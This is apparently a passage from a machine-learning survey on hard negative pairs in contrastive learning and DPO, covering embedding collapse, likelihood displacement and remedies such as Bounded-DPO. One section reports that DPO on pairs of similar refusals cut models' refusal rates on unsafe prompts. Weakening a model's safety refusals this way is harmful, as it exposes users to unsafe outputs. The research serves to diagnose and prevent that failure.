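Extra random responses raised scores by about one point at most, while extra responses with high implicit rewards raised them by 1.6 points on one benchmark and 2.4 on the other. With the high-reward responses, scores were still rising at three responses.

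*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several negatives per example to train models that take both images and text as input. The negatives are images rather than responses. The prompt and answer stay fixed, and training makes the answer more likely given the right image than given one of several wrong images. Performance peaked at three negatives. Using five brought no further benefit and lowered the score on HallusionBench, a test for false statements about images. Li and colleagues suspect that the additional images were redundant or of poor quality.

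The kind of image also mattered. Chen and colleagues compared three images chosen to differ from the right one in various ways with the three most similar images. On a second test of false statements, a 7-billion-parameter model had a false-statement rate of 11.5% with the varied images, 12.5% with the similar ones and 16.7% with random ones. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 13.5%, 19.8% and 16.7%, so the most similar images did worse than random ones. A set of near-identical negatives gives the model the same information several times. These results don't show that three is the best number of rejected text responses, because the task is different and they did not test more than three.

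### Model capacity and hard prompts

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm from hard pairs to the model's limits. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Argilla set, ordered from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to each model's win rate. The curve peaked after 64% of the data for the smallest model, 71% for the middle one and 81% for the largest. Pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a large one too, and a 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs by difficulty as when it ranked them itself.

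The trend fits the idea that larger models can learn finer distinctions. But training on a larger share of the sorted pairs also takes more steps, so the peak might come later for large models because they tolerate longer training. Capacity also can't limit every kind of hardness in the same way, because the models that learned from near misses in the experiments by Lu and colleagues had half as many parameters as the smallest model here.

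Prompt difficulty is a separate variable from pair difficulty. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, define a prompt as hard if the model's own answers to it get a low average reward. For every prompt, they paired the best and worst of five answers. Tulu-3, an 8-billion-parameter model, reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% when trained on the hardest quarter of the prompts and 29.5% when trained on an equal number of other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the win rates were almost equal, at 34.3% and 34.8%.

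These two models have the same number of parameters, so what a model has already learned must matter as well as its size. Improving the chosen responses for the hard prompts did not help, so poor chosen responses are not the whole explanation. The finding also complicates the work of Gao and colleagues. If maths questions have a high held-out loss because the model can't yet do maths, some of the examples they removed were hard prompts rather than hard comparisons.

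### Which conflicts remain

The next table sets out the experiments on text responses by what they varied.

| Study | Meaning of "hard" | Same chosen responses? | Who wrote the responses | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High held-out loss | No | Mostly other models | Easy pairs |
| Pang and colleagues | Small rating gap | No | Other models | Easy pairs |
| Pan and colleagues | Small reward-model gap | Yes | Other models and people | Easy pairs, slightly |
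| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Small reward-model gap | Yes, in some comparisons | The model itself | Wide gaps, but not the widest |
| Chen and colleagues | High implicit reward | Yes | Mostly other models | Hard pairs |
| Lu and colleagues | Similar to a correct solution | No | A larger model | Hard pairs |

Two of the apparent conflicts disappear once the definitions are clear. Near misses in mathematics are hard in that they resemble the chosen response, but easy in that the quality gap is large, so their success does not contradict the poor results with small gaps. Chen and colleagues' preference for rejected responses with high implicit rewards also does not contradict Gao and colleagues' advice to discard pairs with a high loss. Chen and colleagues select only from responses that are clearly worse than the chosen one, whereas a high loss can also come from a reversed label or from a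 chosen response that the model has made less likely.

A pair's loss and its rating gap also measure different things. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps overlapped heavily between easy and hard pairs. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) applies a similar loss to planning problems. In its example, a model gives the correct order a probability of 50% in a pair with a large reward gap, and 8% in a pair with a negligible gap. The second pair gets almost twice the weight, 0.92 against 0.50, although getting it right would gain almost nothing. If real datasets contain many such pairs, discarding them could help even when every label is correct.

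Other disagreements remain. Gao and colleagues advise discarding largely the same pairs that Qi and colleagues prefer to train on. Chen and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both kept the chosen response fixed and varied the quality of the rejected one, but their results conflict. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, win rates fell as they removed the better candidates from the pool, whereas Pan and colleagues got slightly better results with worse rejected responses. Response length may explain some of the difference, because Chen and colleagues report raw win rates and Pan and colleagues report length-controlled ones. The two groups also used different judges and datasets.

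The settings of the loss can also change which pairs look useful. *ξ-DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO with an adjustable margin, needed a mild margin on a dataset with small gaps between responses and a stronger one on a dataset with large gaps. The stronger margin sharply lowered the results on the small-gap data and made the model repeat itself. In the idealized analysis, MC-PO's sampling rule acts like a doubled $\beta$, so comparing it with ordinary DPO at several values of $\beta$ would show how much of its advantage comes from harder rejected responses.

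## Measurements inside trained models: embedding collapse and the falling probability of chosen responses

Accuracy scores and win rates measure how well training worked, but not what changed inside the model. Researchers have therefore also measured where trained models place their embeddings and what probability they assign to each response. In embedding models they found collapse, where different inputs get the same or nearly the same vector. In DPO they found that the chosen responses often become less probable, even though training is meant to encourage them. Pairs whose two items are very similar can cause both problems.

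### Full collapse under a triplet loss

In full collapse, a network gives every input the same vector. All distances are then zero, so every triplet's loss equals the margin, which was 0.2 in FaceNet. The gradient is also zero, so training cannot leave this state.

Training can end in collapse because collapse lowers the loss whenever the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is. Suppose all vectors have length one, and the anchor is 60° from the positive and 5° from the hardest negative. The squared distances are 1 and 0.008, so the loss is 1.19. Moving all three vectors to one point would cut it to 0.2.

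*Hard Negative Examples Are Hard, but Useful* (Xuan et al., 2020) traces the failure to two causes, one of which is normalization. A vector of fixed length can only move along the surface of a sphere, and the gradient that a pair of vectors produces along that surface is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Suppose three vectors lie on a circle, with the anchor at 0°, the negative at 5° and the positive at 60°. The pull between anchor and positive is then ten times as strong as the push between anchor and negative. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves the anchor to 4.5°, the negative to 5.5° and the positive to 55°. The anchor is now closer to the positive, but its angle to the negative has shrunk from 5° to 1°.

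The other cause of collapse is that the network computes the anchor, positive and negative vectors with the same parameters, and inputs with nearly equal vectors tend to move together. Pulling the anchor toward the positive also pulls the negative along, and the three can merge. Three independent vectors would recover, because the next step would move the anchor past the negative.

FaceNet's semi-hard rule avoids the problem by leaving such triplets out. Xuan and colleagues keep them but change the loss. When the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, they drop the pull toward the positive and only push the negative away. With this change, training on the hardest negatives works, and it improved image search on datasets where pictures of the same class vary a lot.

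### When hard negatives restore or lose dimensions

Dimensional collapse is less extreme, because the embeddings still differ but vary along only a few of the available directions. Jiang and colleagues test for it by averaging the embeddings in each class and measuring how much these averages vary in each direction. If the variation in some directions is zero, or orders of magnitude smaller than in the direction with the most variation, the embeddings have collapsed along those directions.

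In the ideal arrangement, all items in a class share one point and the class points are equally far apart. This arrangement also solves the ball-packing problem when there are enough dimensions. With $C$ classes, the dot product between any two class points is $-1/(C-1)$, and the embedding needs at least $C-1$ dimensions. Researchers call this arrangement neural collapse, which is a confusing name because the arrangement is desirable.

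Jiang and colleagues checked how close training gets to it on CIFAR-100. They gave the embeddings 99 dimensions, the minimum for 100 classes, and drew each positive from the anchor's class. In one version, they used labels to exclude the anchor's class from the negatives, which makes the lowest possible loss 0.3105 at every hardness $\beta$, the strength of the exponential tilt toward close negatives.

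| $\beta$ | Loss after 400 epochs |
|---|---|
| 0 (random negatives) | 0.3384 |
| 2 | 0.3603 |
| 5 | 0.3106 |
| 10 | 0.3107 |
| 30 | 0.3222 |

Random negatives left the model stuck with lost dimensions, while a $\beta$ of 5 or 10 brought it almost to the optimum.

Moderate hardness also raised classification accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, far more than in other experiments, probably because the baseline was weak. Jiang and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1, where the loss itself gives hard negatives little extra weight. Tilting with a $\beta$ of 5 at that temperature divides the push among the negatives in the same way as lowering the temperature to about 0.17 without tilting, so a lower temperature might have achieved much of the same gain.

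With same-class items back among the negatives, a $\beta$ of 5 came closest to the ideal arrangement, and higher values moved away from it. Even so, randomly initialized models kept more dimensions when trained with hard negatives than with random negatives.

Hard negatives can help a model that starts poorly, but they can damage a good one when they are chosen without labels. Jiang and colleagues took a model already close to the ideal arrangement and trained it for another 400 epochs. With labelled negatives, it stayed close to that arrangement at every hardness. Without labels, it kept its dimensions when the negatives were random but lost more of them as $\beta$ rose. The average error in the dot products between classes rose from 0.004 at the start to 0.047 at $\beta = 10$ and 0.586 at $\beta = 30$. They suspect the cause is false negatives, which a high $\beta$ favours.

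Normalization also mattered. Limiting the vectors to a length of at most one gave similar results to fixing their length at one. With no limit, every model lost dimensions and none reached the ideal arrangement, however hard the negatives. Models also failed to reach it when the positives were altered copies of the anchor, as in SimCLR. Jiang and colleagues caution that reaching the ideal arrangement on training data does not guarantee better performance on new tasks.

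### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends only on how far the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen response has become 22,000 times less probable.

Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, which they define as the average log-probability of the chosen responses falling while the loss also falls. The lost probability has to go to other responses. They call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen ones and catastrophic if they are much worse.

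To see where the probability goes, the researchers used a single prompt with one-word answers in each training run. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. The models had already learned to give the chosen word through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the chosen word's probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

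| Model | Chosen, rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "Yes" |

The fall in the last row is the largest but harmless, because the model still outputs "yes" with different capitalization or spacing. In the other rows, the chosen and rejected words mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. Displacement occurred with one prompt, one-word answers and an 8-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't require long responses, interference between examples or limited model capacity, the causes proposed in earlier explanations.

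### Why "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden state $h$, and it has an output vector $W_z$ for every word or word piece $z$. The score of $z$ is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$, and a softmax over all the scores gives the probabilities. The softmax's denominator is the same for the chosen word $w$ and the rejected word $l$, so it cancels from their difference:

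$$\log \pi(w \mid x) - \log \pi(l \mid x) = (W_w - W_l)\cdot h$$

To widen this difference, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$. That changes the score of every other word too, in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$. Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of the chosen word falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

$$W_w \cdot W_l + \sum_{z \neq w,l} \pi(z \mid x)\; W_z\cdot(W_w - W_l)$$

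The first term is the similarity of the two words' output vectors. The second is large when the output vectors of other probable words point in the direction $W_w - W_l$.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate stand for strength of negation and the second for how well a word serves as a plain reply. Give "No" the vector (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" is the stronger negation. Adding this vector to $h$ lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, but raises that of "Yes" by 3.

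Starting from $h = (0.5, 3.5)$, with $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities change as follows.

| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 4% | 11% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.9% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.1% | 88% | 0.60 |

The loss falls at every step, even as "Yes" becomes the most likely response. "No" loses score because its output vector has a larger dot product with the vector for "Never" (6) than with itself (5). Only $h$ moves in this example. In the theorem, the output vectors also change, which works against this drop in score.

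### A similarity score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, the hidden states matter too. Razin and colleagues compare them with their similarity score, which they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the summed hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, it is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This simplifies the theorem for longer responses, which multiplies each pair of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients are positive in real models, so they set them all to one.

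To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, spanning the range of scores. They trained a model with DPO on each subset and measured how the log-probability of its chosen responses changed. In all the models tested, this log-probability fell more on subsets with higher scores. On the low-scoring subsets, the chosen responses became more probable, as they should.

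Length may account for part of this success. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden states are positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds positive terms to the score. If every hidden state were the same vector $h$, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score $100 \times 50 \times \|h\|^2$, and swapping the two responses would make the score negative. Pairs with high scores tend to have longer rejected responses. Ranking the pairs by difference in length alone would show how much the hidden states add.

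### A model that learned to refuse less

Much of this displacement is probably benign, since DPO improves many models on general benchmarks even though their chosen responses become less probable. Razin and colleagues looked for harm in safety training, where good responses are easy to tell from bad ones.

The unsafe prompts came from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one of the two was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the winner. Llama already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

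After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models also refused less often on held-out prompts, although the data was meant only to teach refusal. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal over a similar one shifted probability to answers that complied.

Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals had the highest scores. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices in these pairs did not cause the drop.

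Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. A smaller dataset also means less training, so a random 5% of the pairs would be a useful comparison, although less training alone would not explain a rise in the refusal rate.

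### The dispute over edit distance

Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues argued that a small edit distance between the chosen and rejected responses makes DPO lower the probability of the chosen one. An experiment by Chen and colleagues seems to support this. For each prompt in the Nectar dataset, they made a corrupted copy of the chosen response by swapping two of its tokens, the words or word pieces a model reads. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with this copy either as the only rejected response or as one more candidate for MC-PO, their method of favouring candidates with high implicit rewards.

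| Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Always the corrupted copy | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Random, copy among the candidates | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| MC-PO, copy among the candidates | 29.0% | 58.1% |

Training only against corrupted copies of the chosen response ruined the model. Adding a corrupted copy to the candidates lowered ordinary DPO's scores by about 10 points on each benchmark and MC-PO's by 6 to 7, compared with the same training without the copy. Chen and colleagues say that MC-PO resists the noise because it picks negatives that are hard because of their meaning rather than their spelling. It is not obvious why MC-PO would favor such negatives, since a near copy will share most of the chosen response's implicit reward.

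Razin and colleagues found the opposite in natural data. When they repeated the 512-pair experiment with edit distance in place of CHES, the chosen responses became more probable in almost every subset and only slightly less probable in the rest. The dot product of the two final hidden states also failed to predict displacement.

The two results are based on different measurements. Chen and colleagues report win rates rather than probabilities, so their run shows that the model broke but doesn't establish displacement as the cause. Their pairs are also unusual because the two responses differ only in word order, which is scrambled in one of them, so a model can learn to detect the scrambling without learning what makes an answer good. The near misses that Lu and colleagues used in mathematics were also similar to the chosen solutions, but they contained real errors, and training on them raised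 accuracy.

CHES and edit distance also disagree about near copies. Two identical responses have an edit distance of zero, which is the minimum, but their CHES of zero is not extreme, because the score is higher whenever the rejected response has a larger component along $H_w$ than the chosen one has. Edit distance is therefore a poor way to find harmful pairs in an ordinary dataset, but building a whole dataset from trivial edits is still unwise.

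### Pushing down responses that are already unlikely

Another explanation of displacement relies only on the softmax. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a squeezing effect. When training pushes down an option that already has a low probability, most of the freed probability moves to the option that was most likely.

Suppose a model chooses among four words, A to D. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of D raises the score of each other word by $\eta$ times that word's probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table uses $\eta = 1$ and compares pushing down the least likely word with pushing down the most likely one.

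| Word | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

D's probability was already below 1%, yet A's rose by ten percentage points, mostly taken from B and C. If B were the word people preferred, it would have become less likely. Pushing down A instead of D raises the probability of all the other words.

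DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which limits the effect. Where both responses continue from the same text, the two pushes cancel exactly on the scores of all words except the chosen and rejected ones. After the responses diverge, the rejected text gets only the downward push, and squeezing can begin. Shared parameters then spread the change to similar contexts, including those in the chosen response.

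This account predicts that rejected responses do more harm when the model would hardly ever write them. It may help explain why Pan and colleagues got better results after mixing in rejected responses from the model being trained. But such responses can also do harm, as they did in the refusal experiment, where the models wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses.

### Spillover between pairs

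Displacement can also come from other pairs in the dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a gradient step raises a response's probability if that response wins more often in the data than the model predicts. At the first step, DPO predicts a 50% chance of winning for every response, so a response that won its only comparison should become more probable.

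They compared this prediction with the effect of a single gradient step on a real language model. When they trained on one pair, the probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected one fell. The probabilities of most other responses hardly changed, but one with a similar meaning to the chosen response also became noticeably more likely. When they took the step on many pairs at once, the probabilities of many of the chosen responses fell.

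Each pair alone had the intended effect, so the falls must come from interactions between pairs. The proof excludes these interactions by assuming, as Pan and colleagues' proof does, that training can adjust each response separately. If one pair's rejected response resembles another pair's chosen response, lowering the probability of the first can also lower the probability of the second. Filtering pairs by the similarity of their own two responses would not detect this.

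### How the two failures differ

In both collapse and displacement, training is meant to separate two items that the model represents almost identically. Because the model uses the same parameters for both, an update aimed at one also changes the other.

Embedding training and DPO differ in how they affect items outside the loss. Moving two embeddings does not force a third to move in the opposite direction. InfoNCE uses probabilities that sum to one, but they cover only the positive and the listed negatives, all of which appear in the loss. A language model's probabilities cover every possible response. If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, some response outside the pair must become more likely, as "Yes" did when it replaced "No", and the DPO loss does not measure whether that response is good.

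Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) observed this shift directly in *Rethinking DPO*. They trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback and tracked the combined probability of the two responses in each pair. Under DPO, the combined probability fell steadily, and the probability of the rejected responses fell faster than that of the chosen ones.

Full collapse under a triplet loss is also easier to detect than displacement, because the loss stops falling when it reaches the margin. During displacement, the loss keeps falling and the margin between chosen and rejected responses keeps growing, so detecting it requires tracking the chosen responses' log-probabilities separately. Even these don't show whether the probability has moved to better or worse answers. In the refusal experiment, only reading or classifying new responses could reveal the harm.

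### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

Filtering by CHES is the DPO remedy closest to contrastive practice, where HOBIT, for example, penalises negatives that are too similar to the positive. In search, such rules help keep unlabelled answers out of the negatives. In DPO, two refusals can be correctly ranked and still do harm when training pushes them apart.

The most common alternative is to keep all the pairs and add a supervised loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response:

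$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

MixDPO uses only the supervised loss on its difficult pairs. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

The strength $\alpha$ is hard to set. DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response with a weight of at most $\beta$, which is often 0.1, and this weight shrinks as the margin grows. With $\alpha = 1$, the supervised term is at least ten times as strong from the start. Cho and colleagues found that this term drove the probability of the chosen responses toward 100% and moved the model far from the reference model. Their calculations suggest that an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less would leave DPO's behaviour almost unchanged.

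For embeddings, Xuan and colleagues proposed removing the pull toward the positive and keeping the push away from the negative, because in their hard triplets the pull was stronger and moved the negative closer too. Remedies for DPO do the opposite. They strengthen the pull toward the chosen response or weaken the push away from the rejected one, because that push also lowers the probability of the chosen response.

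### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Cho and colleagues argue that the rejected response dominates the DPO loss. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. If a one-word chosen response has a probability of 40%, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.92. Beyond that, the margin can grow only by lowering the log-probability of the rejected response.

*Smaug* introduces DPOP, which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. This discourages displacement, but Cho and colleagues point out that the model can still lower the loss just by making the rejected response less probable.

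Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The mixture cannot drop below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, however far $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ falls. As long as the loss on a pair is no higher than its starting value, the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the mixture is at least its starting value. The chosen response therefore keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, which is half at the recommended $\lambda = 0.5$.

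This guarantee covers one pair trained alone. In a large dataset the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the guarantee does not exclude the spillover that Kim and colleagues observed.

Bounded-DPO resembles a triplet loss with a margin, which ignores negatives that are already far enough away. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the push on the rejected response starts at half the strength of the pull on the chosen one. Once the rejected response is 1/148 as probable as it was under the reference model, the push has fallen to 0.7% of the pull. A 200-token response reaches that point when its log-probability has fallen by an average of only 0.025 per token. Training on long responses may therefore soon consist mostly of imitating the chosen ones.

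The next table compares the four losses on IFEval and GSM8K, with Qwen2.5 models of two sizes.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest in each column, but its lead over the next best method was less than one point, and Cho and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The evidence that it prevents displacement is stronger than the evidence that doing so improves the model.

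In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, which is like raising the temperature for only the negative in contrastive learning. They prove that after one step of their method, the average log-probability of the chosen responses is $(1-f)\,u_1$ higher than after one DPO step. Here $u_1$ measures how much the gradients of the two responses overlap, so it is positive when lowering the probability of one response also lowers the other's.

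On the UltraFeedback test set, the overlap was positive for 71.4% of pairs. Some of these pairs contain very similar responses. In one, both responses to a question are "Female." In another, both say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and only the chosen response calls him the protagonist.

The weaker push reduced the margin between the two responses in 81.7% of pairs, so Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. Their method can outperform DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. But because it uses a single factor for all pairs, it also weakens the push in pairs without a positive overlap, which make up more than a quarter of the total. In those pairs, lowering the rejected response's probability does not lower the chosen one's. A filter based on similarity can leave those pairs unchanged.
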